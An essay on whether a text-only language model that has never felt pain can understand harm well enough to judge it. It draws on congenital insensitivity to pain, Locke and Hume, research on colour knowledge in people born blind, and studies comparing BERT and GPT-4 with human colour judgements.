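# Can a system that has never felt pain learn what harm is well enough to judge it?

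## The question, and what a system without an experience is missing

People can learn a good deal about experiences they have never had. Someone blind from birth can explain that stop signs are red because drivers need to spot them and because people agreed on that colour. Barratt, a staff writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, reported that blind adults reason about the colours of things much as sighted adults do, and that they almost certainly got this understanding from language.

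Pain seems to be different. People with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP), a group of rare inherited conditions, have never felt physical pain. CIP affects about one person in a million, according to an estimate in The Conversation. Oddity Central's *Isaac Brown, the Five-Year-Old Boy Who Feels No Pain* reports that an American boy with the condition put his hands on a working oven burner, unaware that he was injuring himself. MedlinePlus' *Channelopathy-associated congenital insensitivity to pain* explains that people with one form of CIP can tell hot from cold but cannot sense that a hot drink is burning their tongue.

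The two cases are not quite comparable. Isaac was very young, and toddlers who feel pain also touch stoves, though usually only once. The blind people were adults answering a question, while Isaac had not been asked one. The difference might therefore come from the subject (colour or pain), from age, or from whether someone is explaining a thing or acting on it. Which of these matters most bears on the newer question of whether a computer program that has learned about pain only by reading can understand harm well enough to judge it.

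The programs at issue are language models, which learn by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, over an enormous quantity of text. A text-only model gets no images, sound or signals from a body, so it can learn about burns only from what people have written about them. It is an experience-lacking learner, as the blind adult is with colour and Isaac is with pain. The term covers any person or system that has never had a given kind of experience and must learn about it in other ways. Whether language models have any experiences is disputed, but the question about harm assumes that they have never felt pain.

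Most leading models now take in images as well as text, so they are no longer in quite the same position on colour as a person born blind. Images make much less difference for pain. A photograph of a burned hand shows the blisters, and a film might show someone snatching the hand away, but neither conveys the pain itself. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, all causes of CIP affect the nociceptors, the specialised nerve cells that respond to injury. Language models have no nociceptors, no interoception (the sensing of the body's inner state, such as hunger, heartbeat or an ache), and no body to injure.

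Harm is different from suffering. Harm is making someone worse off, whether or not they feel it. Suffering is an experience that is bad for the person or animal having it. Isaac's burns harmed him, but they caused him no physical suffering when they happened. A learner could in principle understand one much better than the other.

### Locke and Hume on the missing idea

In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke argued in 1690 that the names of "simple ideas", such as red or the taste of pineapple, cannot be defined. He reasoned that a definition explains a word through several other words, each standing for a different idea, which works only when the idea being defined has parts. A simple idea has no parts, so people can get it only through the sense that supplies it. Locke told of a studious blind man who, after much reading and many talks with friends, announced that he now understood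 scarlet and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

On this view, knowing the cause of a sensation does not give someone an idea of the sensation either. Locke wrote that someone could have an exact idea of the shape and motion of a sharp piece of steel and get from it no idea of the pain that the steel produces.

People often leave out the claim's limit, which is that words can teach a complex idea to someone who already has the simple ideas that make it up. In Locke's example, a blind man can come to understand a statue from a description because touch has given him the idea of shape, but he can't understand a painting this way because he lacks the idea of colour.

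David Hume made a similar thought into a general principle about the mind. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he held that every simple idea is a fainter copy of an earlier impression, his word for a sensation or emotion as it first strikes us. As evidence he cited people born blind or deaf, who lack the impressions and, he thought, the matching ideas too, without "the least traces of either of them". He allowed one exception, that a man who has seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. Hume thought this case too unusual to overturn the rule, and it doesn't help someone who has never seen any colour, because they have no neighbouring shades to work from.

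Hume later applied the principle to character. In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, he wrote that a man of mild manners can form no idea of inveterate revenge or cruelty, and that a selfish heart cannot easily conceive the heights of friendship. He added that the principle holds here "in a less degree", a large concession because it leaves open how well someone can understand a feeling they have never had.

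Neither man was writing about harm in these passages, but elsewhere in the *Essay*, in the chapter *Of Modes of Pleasure and Pain*, Locke put pain among the simple ideas that we know "only by experience" and said that things are good or evil only in reference to pleasure or pain. Together, these claims imply that a learner that has never felt either lacks the idea that would give "evil" its meaning. Locke did not draw that conclusion, and it would not follow for people with CIP, such as Isaac. By pain he meant trouble of mind as well as of body, and someone who has never felt a burn may have felt grief, fear or boredom. The conclusion would apply to a text-only model, assuming it feels nothing, because it has no such feelings to draw on.

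### What the blind man had, and what he lacked

Many sighted people have also compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, though Locke meant the comparison as a joke at the blind man's expense. In *Aligning sensations*, Spence and Di Stefano (2026) traced it through several centuries of writing about music and art, including the work of the painter Wassily Kandinsky. One explanation they considered is that both are arousing: red suggests danger and power, and a trumpet has to be heard at a distance as a call to action. If so, the blind man had learned something true about scarlet, which is how it relates to other things.

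This is structural knowledge, or knowledge of how an experience relates to its causes and effects and how similar it is to other experiences. For example, *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, points out that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. A man blind from birth who knows this can use it to choose a shirt that goes with his trousers, if someone tells him the colours of his clothes.

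Phenomenal knowledge is knowing what an experience is like from having had it. Locke and Hume both used pineapple as their standard example. Someone who has read that the fruit is sweet, sharp and a little like a strawberry still learns how it tastes from the first bite.

Philosophers often define structural information more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* limits it to what can be expressed using only the vocabulary of logic, mathematics, natural laws and perhaps space and time. The looser everyday sense is more useful for thinking about language models, since the text they learn from is full of ordinary comparisons and causes ("it stung like a wasp", "she couldn't sleep for the ache").

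The philosopher Herbert Feigl, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a Martian without compassion or piety who watches people commemorate an armistice. Feigl supposed that the Martian could predict everything the mourners do and say, but would still lack the imagery and empathy that depend on having had such feelings. Because the example assumes perfect prediction, it doesn't establish whether a real learner could predict people that well. It does show that predicting people is different from sharing their feelings, but leaves open which of the two moral judgement needs.

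Having felt pain does not tell someone who else is in pain now, or how badly. The same holds for colour. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, described a woman called Marianna who grows up in a black-and-white room. Marianna then sees a blue table, a red chair and some abstract paintings, but no sky. She now knows what it is like to see blue, but she may still wonder which of these colours other people see when they look at the sky. Her friends could have told her long before that the sky looks blue to them, and in one sense she would have believed it. A judge of harm constantly needs to know who is in pain and how badly, and often learns this through words.

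Learners can also have knowledge without using it. Elicited knowledge is what a learner can state when asked directly. Spontaneous use is applying knowledge to a case when nothing in the question prompts it. A feature article that Longreads excerpted describes Ashlyn Blocker, a thirteen-year-old from Georgia who cannot feel pain, cooking noodles. When her spoon slipped into the boiling water, she reached in after it "without thinking". Then she looked at her hand, ran cold water over it and called her mother. Cold water is the right treatment for a scald, and if someone had asked her a minute earlier whether boiling water injures skin, she would very probably have said yes. But she used that knowledge only after she had reached in. This is a single anecdote, and people who feel pain are sometimes careless at the stove too, but it shows why a correct answer to a direct question can be weak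 evidence about what a learner will do when no one asks.

### The argument from blindness to language models

The hopeful case for language models borrows its strength from people born blind. If they can come to understand colour through conversation, perhaps a model can come to understand harm through text. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People born blind gain adequate colour concepts from language.
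2. Text-only models are like people born blind in the relevant respects.
3. Harm and suffering are like colour in the relevant respects.
4. An adequate concept is enough for adequate judgement.

The conclusion is that text-only models can gain concepts of harm and suffering from text and use them to judge harm adequately. This is an argument by analogy, so its success depends on which similarities and differences are relevant, and each premise has to establish something different.

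The premise about blindness requires more than knowing facts about colour. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, described the sceptical view in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), which is that a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" and still miss any deeper understanding of colour. Answering this doubt requires showing that blind people have an intuitive theory of colour, an everyday causal understanding of why things are the colours they are. Such a theory lets them infer facts that nobody told them, as in the small case of the stop sign.

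Locke's statue raises a problem for the comparison between blind people and models. A person born blind lacks one sense but has the others, along with a body and a life among other people. When a friend says that scarlet is loud, they know from experience what "loud" means. A text-only model can connect "loud" only with other words, though it has read far more than any person could. The premise depends on whether the blind person's success comes from patterns in language, which the model also has, or from connecting those patterns to the remaining senses.

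The step from colour to harm may be the least secure. A sighted friend can check the sock's colour by looking, but nobody can check someone else's headache that way. Mistakes about colour also mostly do little damage. And pain is bad for the person who has it, while yellow has no comparable feature. Still, much of harm is more like Locke's statue than his painting, because words can describe a lost finger, a lost job or a shortened life without much help from any one sensation.

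The last premise connects a concept to a judgement, and Hume's account of pain makes it difficult for the optimist to defend. Hume thought that the idea of pain is a copy of felt pain, and that it produces aversion when it comes back to mind. A concept learned from text might be accurate in every detail and still produce no aversion.

If a premise failed, the claim that models can judge harm would lose the support that the human evidence seemed to give it. That would not prove that models cannot judge harm, because they might do it well in a way that has no parallel in blind people.

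The argument can also fail even if each premise sounds true, because "adequate" can change meaning between premises. A colour concept is adequate for most purposes if whoever has it can talk sensibly about colours and explain them, but judging harm may require much more. If the first premise uses the lower standard and the fourth requires the higher one, the conclusion does not follow.

### What "well enough" could require

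The least demanding standard is sorting familiar cases, such as recognising that breaking someone's arm harms them and lending them an umbrella does not. A learner could meet this standard by memorising what people usually condemn, without understanding why.

Extending the concept to new cases asks for more. Judging correctly in kinds of case that were not among those learned from is moral generalisation. Suppose that a clinic adopts a drug that stops patients from moving or speaking during a procedure but leaves them awake and able to feel. Written descriptions of pain are full of screams and flinching, and a learner that relied on those signs would find nothing wrong with a patient who lies still. A learner that understood why people in pain cry out would see that the drug had taken away the cry and left the pain. (Anaesthetists have written about patients who were awake and unable to move,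 so a well-read model may already know this example. Finding cases that are new to a model is a problem for anyone who wants to test one.)

A judge of harm must also rank harms by severity, because many decisions involve weighing one against another, such as one person's month of toothache against someone else's broken wrist. Severity is hard to judge from text because people write "agony" about both kidney stones and waiting for exam results, and those in the worst pain are often unable to write.

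Noticing harm unprompted is a separate matter. A runner might ask a model for a twelve-week marathon plan and mention in passing that one shin has ached at night for three weeks. If asked about the ache, the model might say that it can be a sign of a stress fracture. But the runner asked only for a plan, so the ache will change the plan only if the model uses that knowledge without being asked. A quiz about injuries would not measure whether it does.

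The model also has to act on its judgement. It might notice the problem with the runner's shin and put a warning at the top of the plan, but leave a thirty-kilometre run in the first week. Or it might take the run out, then put it back as soon as the runner complains. In either case, it has recognised the danger, but the final plan still includes the run.

These five standards test three things that people often confuse. Sorting, extending and ranking test what a learner knows. The example of the runner's shin tests whether it notices harm, and the example of the long run left in the plan tests whether it is moved by harm, at least in the sense that its judgement affects what it does. How many of the standards a system must meet depends on its job. A program that flags cruel comments for a human moderator could be useful if it did little more than sort. One that answers patients' messages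 overnight without human review would need to meet all five.

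## What people born blind know about colour and sight

The argument from blindness starts from the premise that people born blind gain adequate colour concepts from language. Some early evidence comes from Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described in 1985. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues recount in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye* that Kelli held out her hands when told to look, and hid an object in her pocket when asked to make it so that her mother couldn't see it. She seems to have understood that "look" meant exploring with the hands when applied to her, and something else when applied to her mother.

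Kelli also knew that sighted people could perceive colours and that she couldn't. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that she could say her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. These facts are weaker evidence of understanding than hiding something in a pocket. A child can repeat "grass is green" without understanding it, and early educational psychologists dismissed blind people's words for visible things as "verbalisms", meaning words used without understanding. But to hide something in a pocket, a child has to know that her mother can be right next to it and still not see it.

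Landau and Gleitman suggested that children get part of the meaning of "look" and "see" from grammar. English speakers "look at" things but don't "see at" them, and they can "see that" it is raining but can't "look that" it is raining. These patterns, which blind and sighted children both hear, give them a clue that looking is something a person does and seeing is what may result.

It is harder to find out how much of this knowledge blind adults have, and how closely it matches sighted adults' knowledge. Landau and Gleitman asked a woman blind from birth to define twenty verbs about vision. She explained that to notice something is to see it and also take it in, and that someone could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour. Her definition is good, but definitions leave out most of what people know. For example, someone describing a zebra will mention the stripes and probably not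 the mouth.

### Drawing a map of colour from ratings

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman pointed out that people can say very little about what orange is like, but can easily say that it is more like red than like blue. They proposed that researchers ask how similar each pair of colours is and work out from the answers how people's ideas of the colours are related.

Multidimensional scaling is a technique that uses similarity ratings to arrange items as points, with similar items close together. Suppose someone rates pairs of colour names from 1 (not at all similar) to 7 (very similar), and gives red and orange a 5, orange and yellow a 5, and red and yellow a 3. Subtracting each rating from 7 gives distances of 2, 2 and 4, which fit on a straight line with orange halfway between red and yellow. As the person rates more colours, the line has to bend, because violet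 is close to both blue and red. With enough pairs, the points form a ring, which is the colour wheel. A computer program can find this arrangement by shifting the points until the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible, much as someone could draw a map of a country from a table of the distances between its towns. The method works without any prior assumption that colours form a wheel.

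Marmor in 1978, Shepard and Cooper in 1992, and Saysani and two colleagues in 2018 all used similarity judgements to study colour knowledge in blind people. According to Bedny and colleagues' summary of these studies, the blind groups' answers on average resembled the colour wheel, as the sighted groups' did. But the blind participants varied more. Some reproduced the wheel, while others gave idiosyncratic answers far from it. An average can hide this variation because individual errors in different directions partly cancel out. The studies therefore support a weaker claim than the premise seems to make: people can learn the structure of colour without seeing it, but not everyone who hears the language does.

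The method also can't show whether anyone has phenomenal knowledge. The map records only the distances between colours, which stay the same if the ring is rotated or flipped, so it doesn't show what any colour looks like. The same is true of a map drawn from a sighted person's ratings, so a perfect match between the two maps would show only that both people have the same structural knowledge.

### Peeking, staring and sparkling

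Colour is only part of what language conveys about sight. Bedny and colleagues applied the same method to verbs, with 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults. Each participant rated 2,041 pairs, such as "to peek" and "to stare", at home over two to four weeks. Because the survey took six to eight hours, the researchers included vegetable names written as verbs ("to carrot", "to potato") to check that people were still paying attention. They also collected ratings online from a separate sighted group to measure how much two groups of sighted people differ from each other.

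The blind participants matched this reference group about as closely as the other sighted participants did. For verbs of looking, the correlation with the reference group was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted one, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the pairs. For verbs of giving off light, such as "glow" and "twinkle", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups separated brief looks (peek, glance) from long, intense ones (stare, gawk). Both also arranged the light verbs by intensity and steadiness, so that "blaze" and "flash" are both intense but only "blaze" is steady.

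The test did detect a difference on verbs of touch and sound, where blind participants agreed with each other more than sighted participants did, so it was not simply too insensitive to find one. The researchers suspect that blind people use those words more often in conversation.

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, doubted that the result shows that people learn about sight without any help from the senses. They argued that blind people could relate these verbs to experiences they do have. Staring takes muscular effort and attention, which a blind person knows from experience. Intensity and steadiness, the two features that organised the light verbs, are also features of sounds. A blind person might grasp how a flash differs from a glow by thinking how a bang differs from a hum.

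If they are right, the verb study is poor support for an argument about text-only models, which have never heard anything either. Colour is a stricter test, because people can perceive it only by sight. Blind and sighted people also differ most on colour.

### Guessing what an elephant looks like

Kim and colleagues directly compared knowledge of colour with knowledge of other aspects of appearance. They tested 20 adults blind from birth, recruited at the 2016 convention of the National Federation of the Blind, along with sighted adults in the laboratory and online. In the main task, participants sorted 30 cards, each with an animal's name in Braille or print, into piles by the animals' shape, skin texture or colour. The researchers counted how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, and compared the counts.

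One study tested two accounts of how blind people learn what things look like. The first is that they remember what sighted people tell them, such as "elephants are grey", in which case they should know most about whatever is easiest to describe. The second is that they infer a thing's appearance from the kind of thing it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, and that birds have feathers and wings, can infer that a robin has them without being told.

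Colour was much easier to put into words than texture or shape. The researchers measured this by the chance that two words drawn at random from sighted people's descriptions of the same animal would match, which was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Yet blind and sighted people agreed least about colour. The correlation between the groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made piles of white animals (polar bear, sheep, swan) and pink ones (pig, flamingo), but the blind group did not. Some blind participants were indistinguishable from sighted ones on shape and texture, but none were on colour.

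The blind participants' mistakes also suggest that they were reasoning from the kind of animal. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30 per cent said that elephants do, which is a sensible guess, since both are land mammals and most land mammals are furry. They were no more likely than sighted people to say that a bird has fur. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two are tall with long necks and legs. Most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

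Sometimes this reasoning led them to a more accurate answer than sight would have. Fifty-five per cent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin and only 20 per cent said scales. Sharks do have scales, which are too fine to see easily, but someone who knows that a shark is a fish can infer that it has them.

Another possible explanation for the poor results on colour is that facts that connect with nothing else may be harder to remember. As in Locke's example of the statue, a description of a shape connects with something a blind person has felt, while "white" connects only with other words. Kim and colleagues could not fully rule out this explanation, but they thought it incomplete because blind people learn a good deal about colour in other ways. On either explanation, simply being told an animal's colour is a poor way to learn it.

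### Why things are the colours they are

If blind people are good at inference, the fairest test of their understanding of colour would ask them to infer something about it. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues ran such a test in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). They asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people about 54 real objects of three types: natural things (such as strawberries), artefacts whose colour serves a purpose (such as stop signs), and artefacts whose colour serves none (such as books and cars).

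Some of the questions tested only whether participants knew a common colour for an object, and on these the groups differed a lot. Barratt reports that only half the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. (Some of the other answers may have been defensible, since unripe bananas are green.) Blind participants were also less likely to say "red" for a stop sign.

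Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that two objects of the same type, picked at random, would have the same colour. Both groups thought that two strawberries would probably match, and so would two stop signs, but that two books probably would not. As a control, the researchers asked whether two people would use an object in the same way. Both groups expected people to use a car in the same way but not a leaf, so they were not just assuming that natural things are alike in every respect.

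Blind participants could have learned those answers by hearing about strawberries and cars over the years. To rule this out, the researchers invented objects and asked participants to imagine finding them on a remote island whose people had their own language, tools and machines. Johns Hopkins University's announcement of the study, republished by Neuroscience News, gives two examples: a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and a yellow triangular gadget the size of a thumb. Participants judged how likely another object of the same kind was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave very similar answers. Both groups expected natural objects, and artefacts whose colour had a function, to match more often than other artefacts.

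Blind and sighted participants matched more closely on the invented objects than on the real ones. The study's published data show that blind participants drew a somewhat weaker contrast between real natural objects and things like cars than sighted participants did, and the difference was too large to put down to chance. It almost disappeared with the invented objects. One possible reason is that people judging real strawberries rely partly on remembered facts about strawberries, which puts blind people at a disadvantage, whereas nobody had any facts to remember about the invented objects on the island.

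The researchers also asked people to explain why objects have the colours they do. In both groups, about a third of the explanations for natural things were versions of "it just is that way", and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half the explanations were based on convention and a quarter on visibility. The groups differed more over artefacts whose colour has no function. The most common explanation was that somebody chose the colour because it looked good. This made up 64 per cent of the answers in one group and 44 per cent in the other.

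The polar bear brings out how someone can understand colour and get a particular colour wrong. All the sighted participants said that polar bears are white and explained that this helps them blend in with the snow. Quite a few blind participants said that they are black, to absorb heat and stay warm. That is a perfectly good theory of why an Arctic animal might be black, and it leads to the wrong answer about the fur. (The skin underneath really is black.)

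Causal knowledge of this kind is much more useful for working out how colours behave than for working out which colour a thing has. Someone who understands what stop signs are for can work out that they should all be the same colour and that it should stand out. Orange would work about as well as red, so the person has to remember or see which colour the signs actually are. This is why blind people can reason well about stop signs while being less sure that they are red. Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute, concluded that talking to people "conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts."

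They also understand how people choose colour words. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny described unfamiliar objects that were one colour inside and another outside, or one colour by day and another by night, and asked 20 blind and 15 sighted people which colour name to use. Both groups chose the outside colour and the daytime colour, except that they chose the night-time colour for objects made for use at night. To do this, a blind person has to think about who will be looking at the object and when.

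The premise holds up well for the adults in these studies if an adequate colour concept is an intuitive theory that extends to new cases, but it is only partly true if having one also requires getting ordinary facts right. The samples were also small and perhaps not typical. In the verb study, 22 of the 25 blind participants had at least a bachelor's degree or were studying for one, and people who go to a national convention are likely to have plenty of conversation to learn from. The results therefore show only what language can teach someone with good access to it.

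### Knowing a colour without using it

The researchers in these studies mostly asked about colour directly. In 2007, Connolly and colleagues instead gave people sets of three fruits or vegetables and asked which was the odd one out. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* gives the example of a banana, a pineapple and a lime, where the lime is the odd one out by colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to choose by colour. The groups did not differ on household items, where colour matters less.

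Ignorance of colours doesn't explain this result. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) note in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* that most of Connolly's blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables very accurately, although a few did not. Kim and colleagues point out that even blind people who correctly say that bananas are yellow tend to give colour less weight when judging how similar objects are. In the opening section's terms, these people had elicited knowledge of colour but made little spontaneous use of it.

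This isn't necessarily a failure, since nobody told the participants to sort by colour, and smell and firmness are more useful to a blind person choosing fruit. But like Ashlyn Blocker at the stove, the participants knew a fact and didn't use it.

When a question mentions vision, blind people give it as much weight as sighted people do. Speed and colleagues asked 17 Dutch speakers who were born blind or went blind in early childhood, and 17 sighted ones, how much people experience each of 100 things through sight, touch and other senses. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating for sight was 4.09 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers asked about people in general because they assumed that blind participants would rate sight at zero if asked about themselves. Blind participants also rated touch higher than sighted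 ones did, 3.35 against 2.74, which suggests that their own experience still affected their idea of what people in general perceive.

Some associations come through language in a weakened form. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked 46 people who had lost their sight before the age of three and had no memory of colour, and 46 sighted people, which of the two colours is heavier. Most people in both groups chose red. The reported statistics imply that 42 of the 46 sighted participants did so, and 31 of the 46 blind ones. The blind participants probably learned the association from the way people talk, since it's hard to see how they could have reached it by causal reasoning. Sighted people may learn it the same way, with vision making it stronger.

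Brain imaging suggests a similar difference. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes work by Striem-Amit and colleagues, who found that blind adults' brains respond differently to words for things they cannot perceive, like "rainbow", than to abstract words like "freedom". The response to "rainbow" also differs from the response to "rain", which blind people can hear and feel. So a blind person's concept of a rainbow seems to be more than an abstraction, but not quite like their concept of rain. The brain responses don't show which kind of concept is better to reason with.

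### Word statistics or causal reasoning

Researchers in this debate agree that blind people learn about colour largely through language, but disagree about how they do it. The answer affects how far the human evidence applies to language models.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, argued in 2019 that Kim and colleagues had underrated the patterns in language itself. They used simple algorithms that learn to predict which words appear near which others in large amounts of text. The algorithm gives each word a list of numbers, known as a word embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Nobody programs in any facts about animals or rules for reasoning. The researchers could then check, for instance, whether the list for "shark" was closer to the list for "skin" or the one for "feathers".

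The animal similarities that Lewis and colleagues derived from word embeddings correlated with people's judgements of shape, texture and colour. The embeddings also captured much of the family tree of animals. On the inference account, blind people work out that an ostrich has feathers from knowing that it is a bird. They must first have learned that it is a bird, and Lewis and colleagues showed that word patterns contain this information. The researchers also tested verbs of light. Their algorithm's similarities correlated at 0.63 with blind people's ratings and 0.59 with sighted people's, well below the 0.90 correlation between the two groups.

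Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al*, agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, and that blind people may well learn from it which animals are birds. They objected to the idea that people then learn that birds have feathers by tracking which words occur together. On every aspect of appearance, blind and sighted people resembled each other more than either resembled an algorithm that tracks words this way. The algorithm also made mistakes that no person made, such as classifying goldfish as feathered. A person who hears that "florbs" are a type of bird can infer that they have feathers without first finding "florbs" and "feathers" in similar sentences.

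The mistakes are the strongest part of this reply. Blind people who say an elephant has fur have applied a sound rule to an exception. No such rule would explain why the algorithm said a goldfish has feathers, so the algorithm and the people probably reached their answers in different ways, even where those answers agreed.

Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, raised the different possibility that blind people may learn animal colours by remembering what sighted people say, but that this information is misleading. They counted how often colour words appeared alongside animal names in a large collection of film and television subtitles. "Elephant" appeared more often with "white", "pink" and "blue" than with "grey". People have little reason to mention that an elephant is grey, but they talk about white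 elephants, black sheep and the Pink Panther.

A learner who only counted words would therefore get the colour of some animals wrong, including elephants, but blind people mostly don't. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Ostarek et al*, re-examined the labels that participants had given their piles in the colour-sorting task, and found that blind people were still more likely to give an animal its usual colour than an unusual one. They argued that blind people interpret what they hear. "This crow is white" implies that crows are usually some other colour, and a hotel's being called the Red Lion isn't evidence that lions are red. Understanding such phrases requires knowing why people say things, which a count of neighbouring words leaves out.

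Text about pain probably has a similar bias. People seldom write that a healthy knee doesn't hurt or that a stubbed toe does, so a learner that only counted words would get a distorted picture of what hurts.

Word statistics do better with associations that have no obvious reason behind them. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, studied why many people born blind agree that red is hot and blue is cold. They looked for these associations in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, using a method called projection. Roughly, this means drawing a line from "cold" to "hot" and checking where each colour word falls along it. They found the associations in the statistical structure of language. A blind person could therefore pick up from words alone an association that a sighted person might have learned from glowing embers.

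Blind people may rely on word patterns more than sighted people do. *Embodied language of emotions* reports a study in which Italian speakers linked emotions to parts of the body, and the researchers compared the answers with associations derived from word statistics. The correlation was 0.38 for people born blind and 0.29 for sighted people. The difference is modest and both correlations are low, so word patterns account for only a small part of either group's answers. All the participants could also draw on their own experience of emotions and their bodies.

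The two accounts seem to explain different parts of what blind people know. Word statistics explain well why red seems hot or heavy. They explain the island results less well, because participants there judged how uniform the colours of unfamiliar objects would be partly from what the objects were for. Word statistics might still explain those judgements, since "gem" and "gadget" are ordinary words that appear often in text, and an algorithm could treat a new gem like the old ones. The explanations that blind people give in their own words, including the one about the black polar bear, are harder to derive from associations alone.

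A system trained on text may not be limited to association. In their reply to Lewis, Kim and colleagues suggested that models would learn appearance better if they too made inferences, for example from lions having fur to bears having fur. The algorithms in the 2019 exchange were far simpler than current language models, so the result about goldfish with feathers doesn't show how much a better learner could get from the same text.

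## What language models learn about the senses and the body from text

The argument from blindness works only if text-only models are like people born blind in the relevant respects. Blind people learn about colour largely from what others say, much as a text-only model learns about everything from what others write. But blind adults' judgements about objects on an invented island suggest that they do more than absorb word patterns. The comparison therefore depends both on how much models learn from text and on whether they reach their answers in a similar way to blind people.

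### Colour distances in early language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for the structure of human colour vision in BERT and two similar models. These early language models were very small by today's standards and had learned only from text.

The human data for the comparison came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. The researchers located every sample in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colour whose axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. The farther apart two colours are on this map, the more different they look. The word "violet" is placed at the average position of all the samples that people called "violet".

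The researchers put each colour word into the same simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt", and gave the sentences to BERT. They compared the model's lists of numbers for the colour words, much as Lewis and colleagues did with word embeddings. They then had two sets of distances between the same 18 common colour words, one based on human vision and the other on text.

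The two sets agreed modestly. In both, violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and grey. To measure agreement, the researchers compared two pairs of colours at a time, checked whether the same pair was closer together in both sets, and summarised the results with a statistic called Kendall's tau. BERT processes text in layers, and its best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences, which means about 62 per cent of the comparisons agreed, when guessing would give 50. When the researchers shuffled the colours' positions on the map, the agreement disappeared.

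BERT did hardly better than fastText, a simple set of word embeddings that scored 0.23, so most of what BERT had learned about colour distances may have come from plain word statistics. Colour words that tend to appear in fixed phrases, such as "white" in "white elephant", also matched human vision less well.

### How many colours does a fairy-tale book have?

A map of colour words can't show whether a model understands why things are the colours they are. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and OpenAI's GPT-4 how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have, a question that people rarely answer in writing.

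The 60 objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object serve its purpose but was useless or unhelpful for the other. One pair was a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Someone who has never seen any of these objects can still work out that a children's book should be colourful because children like bright things.

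Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to objects that benefited from them, and by about the same amount. A separate group had rated how much having many colours would help each object do its job, and these ratings correlated with the number of colours at 0.84 for sighted participants and 0.82 for blind ones. GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them, and the size of the effect did not differ detectably from that in people.

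The researchers also compared the estimates object by object, using the average answers of 40 of the sighted participants as a reference. The other 19 sighted participants correlated with this reference at 0.72 on average, and the blind participants at 0.59. Both groups correlated with GPT-4 at only 0.50. Some of that gap may arise because averaging 40 people's answers smooths out individual quirks, while GPT-4 is a single system with its own. For example, relative to its other answers, GPT-4 gave tape for scrapbooking a far higher number than either group did.

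The pairs give a finer test, because subtracting the estimate for the instruction manual from the estimate for the fairy-tale book removes what they share as books and leaves the difference their purposes make. GPT-4's differences correlated with blind people's at 0.60, but with sighted people's at only 0.23, which could easily be due to chance. On the face of it, this supports the comparison between models and blind people. Both learned about these objects' colours from language, and their estimates are similar to each other but differ from sighted people's.

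However, blind people's differences also correlated with sighted people's, at 0.51, so the two groups shared something that GPT-4 did not clearly share. Hauptman and colleagues concluded that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness in partly different ways. With only 30 pairs, all these figures are imprecise, and they can't show what the two groups shared.

In explaining their answers, a blind participant reasoned that an instruction manual would need to be one colour so that people could find it among other booklets, while a sighted participant relied on experience of manuals. GPT-4 wrote that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. Because GPT-4 wrote as if it were sighted, its explanation reveals little about how it reached its number. Hauptman and colleagues left open whether GPT-4 has anything like an intuitive theory of colour or relies on an enormous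 memory for text.

### Rating words for feeling, sense and movement

Colour is a small part of what a text-only model has never experienced. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range, using about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as valence (how good or bad the thing named is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). Others measured how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, including interoception, or by moving each of five parts of the body.

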